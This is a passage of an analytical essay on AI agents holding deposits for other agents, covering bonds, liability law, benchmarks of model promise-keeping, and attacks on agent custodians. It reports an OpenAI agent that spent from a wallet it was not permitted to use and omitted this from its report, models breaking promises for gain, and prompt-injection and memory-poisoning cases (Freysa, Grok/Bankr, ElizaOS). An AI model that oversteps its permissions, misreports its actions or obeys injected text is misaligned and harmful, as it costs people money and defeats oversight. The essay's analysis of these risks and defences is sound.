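To be safe from the start, the underwriter would need a reserve of 100,000 dollars, as much as the custodians hold. If capital costs it 0.5 per cent a month, this reserve adds 50 cents to the cost of each policy, compared with 1 cent for a 2,000-dollar reserve.

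An underwriter can reduce the danger by limiting how much it insures on any one model. With ten models and 100 custodians on each, an attack on one model would cost 10,000 dollars. But custodians can share other weaknesses, such as the same wallet software, and an operator can change models after buying the policy. Reid and colleagues warn that failures among agents on the open internet can appear at the scale of a whole population. If custodians post bonds in a marketplace's own token, a mass theft could also destroy the value of that collateral just as depositors need it.

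### Who is liable

A can't sue B itself, so it has to try to hold B's operator responsible. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) for countries to adopt, and the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on it without a vote. UNCITRAL's guide to the law describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

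Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on who is treated as having taken an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who used the system to take them. A court could identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result doesn't by itself exempt the operator. If B sends A's 100 dollars to a stranger, the law will therefore normally treat the transfer as an act of B's operator.

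This doesn't settle whether the operator has to repay A. The guide separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability, which depends on the contract and other law. An operator that had promised to return the money would probably be liable, but its terms might exclude losses from attacks. The model law also leaves open any claim the operator may have against the company that supplied the model.

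An optional article covers unexpected actions. Suppose B returns 10,000 dollars instead of 100. Under this article, A could not rely on the payment if B's operator could not reasonably have expected it and A knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake.

The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. A newer Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt this and other recent UNCITRAL laws, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

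Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, argue that the useful question about an agent is whose authority it carries. They leave open who should pay when an agent exceeds that authority, especially if it has passed work to other agents. They also warn that a payment from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet may leave a victim with no person to pursue and no court to turn to. Both have a commercial interest in the subject, since Fisher runs the company Integra Ledger and McCormack heads the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes.

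The threat of a lawsuit works like a bond, except that B's operator doesn't have to post any money in advance. At δ = 0.95, it could replace the 60-dollar bond only if the operator expected to pay at least 60 dollars on average after a theft. Few depositors would go to court over 100 dollars, so the threat is weak for small sums. An underwriter that has paid hundreds of similar claims has much more reason to sue.

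### Licences for holding other people's money

B's operator may also need a licence. Under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL text, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law, so a company can't avoid licensing rules by letting an agent hold the money.

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires businesses that hold crypto-assets for clients to obtain authorisation and keep those assets separate from their own. These businesses are liable for losses attributable to them, up to the market value of the lost assets. The transition period for existing firms ended on July 1, 2026. The regulation does not cover fully decentralised services with no intermediary, but a company that runs B and charges a fee would find it hard to claim that exception.

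California's Escrow Law allows only licensed corporations to run an escrow business, including over the internet, though it exempts banks, lawyers and some others. A marketplace that holds buyers' payments until its agents finish their work may therefore need a licence, even if software makes every decision.

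## How do language-model agents behave when they owe something to another?

The right size for a bond or an insurance premium depends on how often custodians fail. The examples so far used assumed failure rates, but researchers have begun to measure them in games where one language model owes something to another.

### Promises on a board of coloured tiles

The experiment closest to B's situation is CT-Bench, a board game that Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a board of 16 tiles and try to reach the green goal tile in the opposite corner. Each step uses up a chip of the tile's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player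 that doesn't scores nothing.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player needs two chips from the other to finish. On 40, only Blue needs help, and on the remaining 20 neither does.

In the version most like custody, the players exchange promises instead of trading chips directly. Red might promise to supply the chips for two of Blue's later steps onto red tiles if Blue does the same for Red on blue tiles. When Blue reaches a red tile, the software asks Red whether it will honour the promise, and Red can refuse. To honour it, Red must give up a chip worth 5 points. If Blue has already supplied all the chips Red needed, Red is in the same position as B at the end of the month.

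Each of six models played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Promises broken | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 43% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 26% |

Wyse and colleagues report an overall mean of 32 per cent. Agent A can tolerate a failure rate of about 3 per cent, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 failed less often than that.

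### Unable or unwilling to pay

CT-Bench counts a promise as broken whether the player refused to hand over a chip or had no suitable one, and the published results don't separate the two. But a shortage of chips can't explain many of the failures. The board has seven red tiles, so Red's 14 chips are enough for both players to step on each one once. Red can run out only if the players keep going back over the same tiles. Red could also have broken a promise because it offered a colour it never had. Models do make mistakes like this. In one negotiation, GPT-4.1 offered a red chip for a blue tile.

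Games between different models are clearer evidence of unwillingness. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with two of the other models on the 20 boards where each player needs the other. The model listed first in each row played Red, which moves first.

| Pair | Promises kept by Red | Promises kept by Blue | Red's average score | Blue's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 of 55 | 41 of 41 | 69.5 | 60.5 |
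| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 40 of 40 | 38 of 54 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 30B | 6 of 22 | 0 of 31 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1 | 6 of 102 | 34 of 43 | 51.5 | 3.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which broke about a quarter of its own and finished 7 to 9 points ahead. When Qwen3 30B moved first, it let GPT-4.1 supply what it needed to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. It averaged 51.5 points in these games, compared with 5.8 against a copy of itself. Self-play can therefore hide the danger of a dishonest model, because two copies of it both fail, while the same model does well against a partner that meets its obligations.

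Even Claude Haiku 4.5's perfect record is limited evidence for A, which would want to see a run of about 102 kept promises.

On some boards, one player also stops needing the other before the game ends. If both tiles next to the goal are blue, Blue can finish without help, but Red depends on Blue to the end. Players with this advantage broke about 30 per cent of their promises at the final tile. That is close to the overall rate, so it isn't evidence that the advantage itself made them less honest.

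### What contracts changed

Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate a contract before the first move, for up to eight turns. They tested three kinds:

- **A coded contract for tiles.** A separate model turns the agreement into a list of tiles and payers, which both players must accept. Software then takes each chip automatically. A player that can't supply a chip it owes immediately gets a score of zero.
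- **A plain-language contract for tiles.** Nobody writes up the agreement. Before each move, a judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether it covers that move.
- **A coded contract for points.** Each player can promise the other up to 20 of its own points if it reaches the goal, which gives the partner a reason to help.

| Contract | Games in which both players finished | Informal promises broken |
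|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 32% |
| Coded, for tiles | 79% | 29% |
| Plain language, for tiles | 57% | 33% |
| Coded, for points | 62% | 30% |

The coded contract for tiles helped most. It hardly changed how the models treated promises outside the contract, but it made those promises less necessary, and the models made 38 per cent fewer of them. Qwen3 30B still broke 94 per cent of its informal promises, yet both players finished in 68 per cent of its games, up from 26 per cent. This supports putting A's deposit under the control of code rather than looking for a trustworthy custodian.

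On boards where only Blue needed help, the coded contract raised Blue's average score by 68 per cent but made no significant difference to Red's. Both players did better than they would have alone in 6 per cent of games with a contract and in none without one. Red therefore had little reason to sign, much as a custodian has little reason to accept strict terms that protect only the depositor.

On the boards where the players most needed each other, the plain-language contract lowered the share of games that both finished to 46 per cent, from 61 per cent without a contract. With the coded contract, the share was 79 per cent. Errors by the judge model do not obviously explain the drop. It wrongly approved only three of 1,155 moves, although this figure leaves out any moves it wrongly refused.

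Players with the plain-language tile contract seem to have relied too much on an incomplete agreement. Under both the plain-language and coded contracts, each player secured payment for about 1.3 of the two tiles it needed. To fill the gap, players proposed an average of three further deals per game under the coded contract, compared with 1.4 under the plain-language one. When players with the plain-language contract turned down a deal, they usually said that the contract already covered them.

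A points contract resembles a fee that B collects only when A gets its money back. It lowered the share of broken promises at the final tile from 30 to 21 per cent among players that could finish without help.

### A trust game between models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile in *CoopEval*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. Every model played with every other, in four games:

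- the prisoner's dilemma
- a pricing game in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other
- a game in which three players decide whether to pay into a shared pot
- a version of the trust game

In this trust game, an investor has already given a trustee 1 dollar and decides whether to give 4 more. The money grows fourfold, and the trustee either splits the proceeds equally or keeps them all.

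| | Trustee shares | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor entrusts 4 more** | Both get 10 | Investor 0, trustee 20 |
| **Investor entrusts no more** | Investor 6, trustee 2 | Both get 4 |

The two players choose at the same time, so the trustee doesn't know whether the larger sum has arrived, whereas B knows what it holds.

In single play, the newer models chose the selfish action almost every time in all four games, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of them. The researchers then added one of these arrangements:

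- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each player sees what its new partner did recently. In a fuller version, it also sees what that partner's earlier partners had done.
- **Mediation.** The players vote on a rule that will act for everyone who delegates to it.
- **Contracts.** The players vote on payments that depend on what each of them does. The payments take effect if everyone accepts.

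The table gives the average score in the trust game and the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the models achieved across all four games.

| Arrangement | Average points in the trust game | Investors that entrusted the extra money | Gains achieved across four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single play | 4.56 | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 9.31 | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 8.00 | 67% | 32% |
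| Reputation, fuller records | 6.55 | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 8.83 | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 8.67 | 78% | 80% |

The third column follows from the payoffs. The two players' points add up to 20 if the investor entrusts the extra money and to 8 if it doesn't, whatever the trustee does. The average score therefore shows how often investors took the risk, but not how often trustees shared. The high scores when the game was repeated suggest that most trustees shared, since investors would otherwise have had little reason to keep entrusting the money.

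Contracts did best overall, but repetition did best in the trust game, perhaps partly because the models had difficulty writing good contracts for it. Claude's proposed contracts would have made cooperation a stable outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models.

The trustee also faced a much weaker temptation than B does. By keeping the proceeds, it would gain 10 points at once and lose 6 in each later round if the investor stopped trusting it. Honesty is therefore worthwhile for the trustee if δ is at least 0.625, well below the 0.8 in the experiment, whereas B needs a δ of at least 0.98.

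Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma and found about the same level of cooperation at 70, 80 and 90 per cent. But any chance above 50 per cent makes cooperation worthwhile in that game, so the test can't show whether a model would start to defect if the chance fell too low, which is what A most needs to know.

### Why reputation worked poorly

Across the four games, reputation was at most about half as effective as repetition, and extra information about past partners worsened the results. The models often mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing them a longer history also tended to reduce cooperation, perhaps because they handled long records badly.

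The models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A marketplace would need the opposite, since a thief could otherwise gain by taking a new name. The comparison is imperfect because partners without a history appeared only in the first round, when every player was new. Still, it gives little support to the idea that agents will check one another's records and reward honesty without further help.

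The results were more encouraging when Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition between models. Models that scored well became more common, as they might if operators switched to whichever model earned the most. In the trust game, average scores rose almost to the maximum of 10 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but stayed at about 4.5 in single play. Operators that care only about profit may therefore choose cooperative models, but only where market rules reward cooperation.

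### Models told to put themselves first

Both experiments instructed the models to be self-interested. CoopEval told them to maximise their total points. CT-Bench went further and told each model that it was "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score", and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. A player that already has what it needs can't hand over a promised chip without disobeying this instruction.

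Wyse and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that an agent should put the interests of the person it acts for first unless told otherwise. But an honest operator would tell a custodian to return deposits, and neither study repeated its games with such an instruction. The results are better evidence of what B might do for an operator that puts profit above everything else. Even then, a model may keep nearly all its promises, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

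CoopEval also removed almost every sign that one player owed another something. The models saw two actions, labelled A0 and A1, and a list of points, with no mention of money, trust or anything to give back. This stopped them from recalling a famous game by name, but it also gave a model trained to respect other people's property no reason to think that any was involved.

The stakes were only points, and the models are old. All six models in CT-Bench, and all but GPT-4o in CoopEval, date from 2025. Affonso's comparison of older and newer models suggests that the successors of these models may behave quite differently.

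Markets where agents hold real goods and money for one another would be a better test. Standard benchmarks provide little evidence about how agents handle obligations. Among the hundreds that three public leaderboards tracked in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two that dealt with multi-agent systems. One was Vending-Bench, which mainly tests whether an agent stays coherent over a long period.

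### What models expect a trustee to return

A depositor may itself be a language model, and its willingness to deposit will depend on what it expects to get back. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured these expectations in 20 models using a trust game in which any money sent to the trustee triples.

1. The researchers showed a model five past transactions, with the amounts that the trustees had received and returned.
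2. The model predicted what share of 100 tokens the next trustee would return.
3. A program used this prediction to generate five new transactions.
4. The model saw only the new transactions and made another prediction. The process continued for 30 rounds.

In this method, each round passes on only part of the original information, and the model's own assumptions fill the gaps. The researchers started with return rates from 10 to 90 per cent, but within about 20 rounds the starting rate no longer mattered and the results reflected the model's prior, meaning its expectations before any evidence.

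In the experiments that Johnson and Mislin pooled, human trustees returned an average of 37.2 per cent of what they received. Since the money triples, senders break even at 33.3 per cent. GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to the human results, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. Some models' predictions clustered around two values, as if trustees were either generous or mean.

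These figures are predictions about another player, and a model could expect others to steal while being honest itself. Yan and colleagues checked this once by asking GPT-4.1 to play the trustee. Its prior predicted its own decisions with a correlation of 0.82, but a calculation that started with every return rate equally likely reached 0.79, so the prior added little.

GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on how the sender was described. It predicted that a trustee would return about 18 per cent to a sender described as neither warm nor competent, and 45 per cent to one described as both. On a transfer of 10 dollars, the first sender would get back about 5.50 dollars and the second about 13.40. A custodian that acted on such predictions would repay people according to how warm and competent they seemed, even though A is owed the full 100 dollars either way.

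### Promises dropped on the wrong person's word

An agent can also fail to keep a promise when it gains nothing by breaking it. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (October 2026) placed an assistant in a simulated office chat. The assistant promises a worker, Alice, to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. Someone may later tell the assistant not to do it. Only Alice, a person she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorises can release the assistant from its promise, so a manager can't do so on rank alone.

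The table shows how the assistant behaved when it had no policy to follow. The middle column counts cases in which a colleague or another bot tried to cancel the task, directly or with a hint, and the assistant dropped it without asking Alice.

| Model | Dropped the task although nobody cancelled it | Dropped it on the word of someone with no right to cancel | Did it anyway after Alice cancelled |
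|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 8% | 18% | 69% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 31% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 58% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B mostly forgot the task, dropping it about as often when nobody had cancelled it as when the wrong person had. The figures in the first column are partly due to a flaw in one of the six tasks, which left out the text the assistant was supposed to post. Some models replied by requesting the text instead of posting. This probably explains nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17 per cent, or about one case in six.

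Larger models were too ready to obey. When a colleague told them directly to drop the task, Qwen3.8 27B did so in 89 per cent of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 per cent. Sol's average in the table is lower because it usually asked Alice when it received only a hint or a notice from a bot. Wei and colleagues describe this as deference, because the models followed the conversation but treated a direct request as decisive whoever made it. If B behaved the same way, it might keep A's deposit after one of A's colleagues wrote that it need not be returned.

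The smaller models more often lost track of what Alice had said. Qwen3.5 9B would acknowledge her cancellation and then book the room a few messages later, when the agenda was final. A custodian could make the same mistake by sending A's money to an account just after A had said the account was closed.

A written policy and a ledger of promises corrected different mistakes. Adding one paragraph on who may cancel a request reduced how often GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a task on the word of someone not allowed to cancel it, from 28 to 1 per cent. The paragraph did little for models that lost track of cancellations. For these, the researchers added a ledger in which the model recorded each promise and any change to it. Four of the five models tested with the ledger almost never carried out a task that Alice or her delegate had cancelled.

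But without the policy, the models also wrote false cancellations into the ledger in 42 to 85 per cent of the cases where someone without the right to cancel tried to do so. Combining the ledger with the policy worked best. GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly with both, up from 49 per cent with the policy alone, while Qwen3.5 9B improved only from 44 to 48 per cent. An operator could avoid relying on the model by keeping the ledger in ordinary software that changes an entry only when A has signed the request.

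### Promises an agent has no means to keep

B may also promise something it can't do. Many assistants run only when a user writes to them. If B is one of these and promises to return A's money on day 30, it won't be running that day unless something starts it.

*Empty Commitments*, also from October, measures how often models make promises they cannot keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and calls back from a colleague. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they promised something impossible in 37.2 per cent of their replies. In another 8.7 per cent, they claimed to have already done what was asked.

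GPT-6.1 Sol classified the replies, and human checks showed that it was sometimes too strict. Correcting for this lowers the estimated failure rate from 45.9 per cent to at least 31.5 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol classified only 4.4 per cent of its own replies as failures, and it usually told the user that it could not do what they had asked.

Giving the open models a scheduling tool cut the failure rate to 14.8 per cent. But in 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the tool, the model never used it, so the user would see a confident promise and nothing would happen on the day.

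Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the right tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite the bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

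Checking and rewriting worked best, but it removed the false promise without scheduling the missing action. Neither of the other remedies made the models more likely to use the scheduler when a promise depended on it. The study also counted a promise as sound if the model called a suitable tool, even if it entered the wrong date.

An honest reply that B can't return the money on day 30 would at least warn A not to make the deposit. If B's operator wants to accept such deposits, then as soon as one arrives, its software can schedule the day-30 transfer back to A, and refuse any deposit it can't schedule a return for. The return then doesn't depend on whether the model remembers its promise or calls the right tool.

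## How can an honest custodian be tricked or robbed?

Even if B's operator has scheduled software to return A's deposit, an attacker may take the 100 dollars before day 30. The table shows four ways this can happen to a custodian that intends to return the money.

| Route | What the attacker does | How B could lose A's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or prompt injection | Sends text that misleads B's model | B obeys a line in an invoice and pays a stranger |
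| False memories | Plants an entry in the records B consults | B reads that A has a new address and pays it |
| Stolen keys or tools | Takes over the wallet or the software that orders payments | The money leaves without any decision by B's model |
| Flawed contract code | Exploits a mistake in the contract that holds the money | The contract's own rules let a stranger withdraw it |

### Persuasion and prompt injection

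Freysa was a language-model agent that guarded a prize fund in a public contest in November 2024. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and a player who got it to pay out won the whole fund. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, and 70 per cent of the fees went into the fund, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. By the end, 195 people had sent 482 messages and the price had reached $444.36, according to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*. The winner told the model that its function for paying money out was for accepting money, and then offered to donate $100. The model called the function, which sent the winner the whole fund of $47,316.

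The winner succeeded without changing the model's goal of protecting the fund, because the model was wrong about what its own function did. Attackers also need to succeed only once. If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99.8 per cent of them has a 62 per cent chance of failing at least once in 482. Freysa's players had to pay for every attempt, but an attacker can email B for free.

A larger loss followed in May 2026. Bankr, a service that carries out crypto transactions people request in posts on X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok, the platform's chatbot. An attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok reportedly decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth 155,000 to 200,000 dollars, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a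 tweet*. Bankr's developer said 80 per cent of the money came back.

The attacker never had the wallet's key. Grok translated a message and the bot carried out an order, both ordinary tasks, but the bot accepted text from another model as permission to spend. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to weak controls over prompts and wallet permissions. An earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the developer said a rewrite had left out that rule. A custodian's past resistance to attack is therefore weak evidence of its security after an update, even if its model stays the same.

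### False memories

A custodian that works for a month has to consult records of earlier events, and an attacker may be able to add to them. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* on ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose agents managed more than 25 million dollars in total. They first made a simple request in a reply on X, and an agent sent them a small amount of real cryptocurrency. Labelling outside text as untrusted data stopped that attack.

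It did not stop false memories. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. The researchers sent the agent a Discord message containing an invented record of past exchanges. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end, but it stored the whole message. When a different user later asked it on X to send some test coins, it sent them to the researchers' address.

Patlan and colleagues then tested four models on 135 blockchain tasks. Injected text almost never fooled the strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories succeeded in 55.1 per cent of cases against the most advanced reasoning model. The models are now old. The test also placed the false entries directly in the records, so it shows how models behave once an attacker has planted such entries but doesn't measure how often attackers would manage to plant them.

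Extra training gave better protection than warnings in the prompt. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on examples that included false memories cut successful attacks from 103 to 2 out of 121. These tests used only single-step tasks. Even a success rate of 1.7 per cent per attack would be too high if B faced two such attacks a month, because B would lose the deposit about 3.4 per cent of the time and A can tolerate only 2.9 per cent.

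Mao and colleagues recommend tagging each stored entry with its source and time, rejecting entries from untrusted sources, letting old entries expire, and regularly comparing the rest with blockchain records. These measures make B less useful, since it can't learn from strangers and must look up expired facts again.

### Stolen keys and tools

An attacker that controls the wallet doesn't need to deceive a model. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after five months of preparation. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own report:

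1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new computer and new login details, but by then the attackers knew what his job was and who he worked with.
2. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a job, attended interviews with a company that did not exist. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
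3. On October 20, the attackers used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

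The unauthorised withdrawals lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), although early reports said 20 minutes. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that a private key had leaked. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) suggested that the attackers had instead hijacked the system that sends payment instructions to the vault. Keeping B's key inside protected hardware would not prevent this kind of theft if an intruder could send instructions to the program that uses the key.

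The intruder may be an AI agent. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and failed to get the free tokens it needed for a test. It paid the fees from a funded wallet it had no permission to use, as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. The tokens were on a test network and had little real value.

### Flaws in contract code

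If a smart contract holds the deposit, attackers can search its public code for mistakes. In November 2025, an attacker took more than 120 million dollars from the trading application Balancer by exploiting the way its code rounded numbers.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study with Anthropic of how well AI agents find such mistakes. They gave ten models simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020, and the models produced working attacks on 207. Since the models might have read about some of these attacks in training, the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 broke 19 of them, which would have been worth up to 4.6 million dollars. Two of the flaws accounted for 92 per cent of that sum.

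The researchers then had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One contract had a function that was meant only to calculate rewards, but anyone could use it to credit themselves with tokens. The other didn't check who was withdrawing its fees. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact its developer, and four days later a real attacker took about $1,000.

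GPT-5's search cost $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 for each flaw it found. Searching contracts that each hold one $100 deposit would not be profitable at that price. But if 1,000 depositors share a standard contract to save money, it holds $100,000 and is well worth attacking. Xiao and colleagues found that the proceeds of an attack depended mainly on how much the contract held, and little on the complexity of its code. Their figures are a year old, and the cost of a successful attack was falling quickly.

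Defenders can run the same search before they release a contract, but it can miss flaws. The Canadian company Coinkite used AI tools to review the software in its Coldcard wallets. The tools missed a flaw in how the software's components interacted, and attackers stole more than 100 million dollars in bitcoin, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026).

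### Telling robbery from theft

After any of these attacks, A sees only that its money has gone to an unfamiliar address. It would see the same if B's operator had stolen the money.

B may have little evidence to offer. Mao and colleagues note that a prompt injection can be hard to reconstruct afterwards, and Patlan and colleagues found that tampering with a memory database leaves few traces. Even if B's log contains the attacker's message, B's operator could have sent it from another account. A also can't rely on the model's own report. Ofonagoro (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that OpenAI's model left its unauthorised spending out of its report. Records made by the payment software are better evidence if B's operator can't edit them.

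Binance could point to outside investigators. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group within days, although North Korea denies it. Nobody will investigate a 100-dollar theft that way.

A must therefore decide how to treat a loss it can't explain. If it forgives every loss that B blames on an attacker, B can steal and keep A's business, so the largest safe deposit is a single fee of 2 dollars. If A leaves for good after any loss, it deters theft but also punishes an honest custodian for being robbed. Suppose attackers rob B in 1 per cent of months. Returning the deposit is then worth

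*f*/(1 − 0.99δ)

to B. At δ = 0.98 this is about 67 dollars, so the largest safe deposit falls from 100 dollars to 67. An honest B would also have an 11 per cent chance of losing A's business within a year. If A came back after 12 months, an honest B would suffer less, but the largest safe deposit would fall to about 21 dollars.

The strict policy does give B a reason to pay for good security. Binance's customers reacted similarly after the theft. Although the exchange had promised to cover all losses, they withdrew a net $4.72 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026).

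Insurance claims raise the same problem. A policy that covers robbery but excludes theft by the custodian leads to a dispute over every loss, and one that covers both gives a dishonest custodian a reason to stage a robbery.

### Spending caps

B's operator can limit a loss without knowing which attack to expect. Suppose that software outside the model's control lets at most *c* dollars leave the wallet per hour, and that somebody stops all payments *T* hours after a theft begins. The attacker can take no more than *c* in each of those hours, so

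loss ≤ *cT*.

Say B holds 100 dollars for each of 1,000 depositors and can pay out no more than 500 dollars an hour. If the operator stops a theft after six hours, B loses at most 3,000 dollars, or 3 per cent of what it holds. If the theft goes unnoticed for 60 hours over a long weekend, B could lose 30,000 dollars.

The formula assumes that *T* is a whole number of hours and that the cap applies to every 60-minute period. A fractional *T* must be rounded up, because the attacker can take the full 500 dollars in the first minute of an hour. If the cap resets on the hour, the attacker can take 500 dollars at 12:59 and another 500 at 13:01, which adds *c* to the possible loss.

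Binance lost an average of about 1.6 billion dollars an hour. A cap of 100 million an hour would have limited a four-hour theft to 400 million, but it would also have made customers wait about 47 hours to withdraw the 4.72 billion dollars they took out afterwards. B would face a similar problem if all 1,000 deposits were due on the same day, since returning 100,000 dollars at its cap of 500 an hour would take more than eight days. If the due dates were spread evenly over the month, B would need to return only about 139 dollars an hour, and the cap would rarely delay anyone.

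An attacker can lengthen *T* by stealing too slowly to attract attention. At 5 dollars an hour, a thief would collect 3,600 dollars in 30 days, more than a faster thief could take in six hours at the cap. A daily check of the balance against what B owes would expose both thefts. The operator must also protect the cap, because an intruder who spends nine days in the developers' systems, as Binance's attackers did, may be able to raise it. If one attack works on *n* agents with the same cap, the operator's total loss can reach *ncT*.

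Fast detection also helps recover money. After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-backed tokens, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*). Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze stolen coins.

### Delays and several signatures

The operator can also delay every transfer above a certain size, for example by 24 hours, so that a person or a monitoring program can cancel it. An attacker could split a large transfer into small ones, so the operator still needs a cap on the total of small transfers.

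A delay does almost no harm in safekeeping, because B can start the return on day 29, but it can be very expensive for an agent that trades. In the earlier atomic swap, B had one hour to collect A's coins after A revealed the secret. If B had to move the coins through a process that took 24 hours, it would miss the deadline and lose 100 dollars.

When moving the money requires several signatures, one stolen key is not enough. Suppose each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, each signer is offline 2 per cent of the time, and the signers fail independently.

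| Signatures required | Chance that a thief gets enough keys in a year | Share of the time that B can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 2% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 5.9% |

Requiring two of three keys is better than relying on a single key in both respects, but B must wait for a second signer each time. Mao and colleagues warn that this delay may be too long for high-frequency trading agents.

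The figures are too optimistic if the signers share a weakness. Three copies of the same model may all accept the same false invoice, and three people may all approve a false transaction if the details they see come from one infected computer. A better combination might be a language model, a person using a separate device, and a simple program that approves payments only to known addresses.

### Keeping untrusted text away from payments

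Patlan and colleagues consider removing an agent's ability to send money, but point out that this would make the agent useless for much of the work people want it to do. Less drastically, the operator can separate reading from paying. One model reads invoices and emails but can't order a payment. It fills in a short form with the seller's name and the amount, and ordinary code checks that the seller is on a list of approved recipients before any money moves. CryptoSlate recommends a similar separation, with a new confirmation from the user before each payment. Bankr already offered lists of approved recipients, and such a list could have blocked the transfer from Grok's wallet.

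This separation slows the agent down when it uses a new seller, because somebody has to approve the address first. It also leaves the attacker some influence, because a false invoice can inflate the amount owed to an approved seller, and an agent that chooses between sellers has to read what they write about themselves. Proof-Carrying Contracts are more flexible. The agent can pay anyone the agreed clauses permit, but only if it can prove that each payment complies with them.

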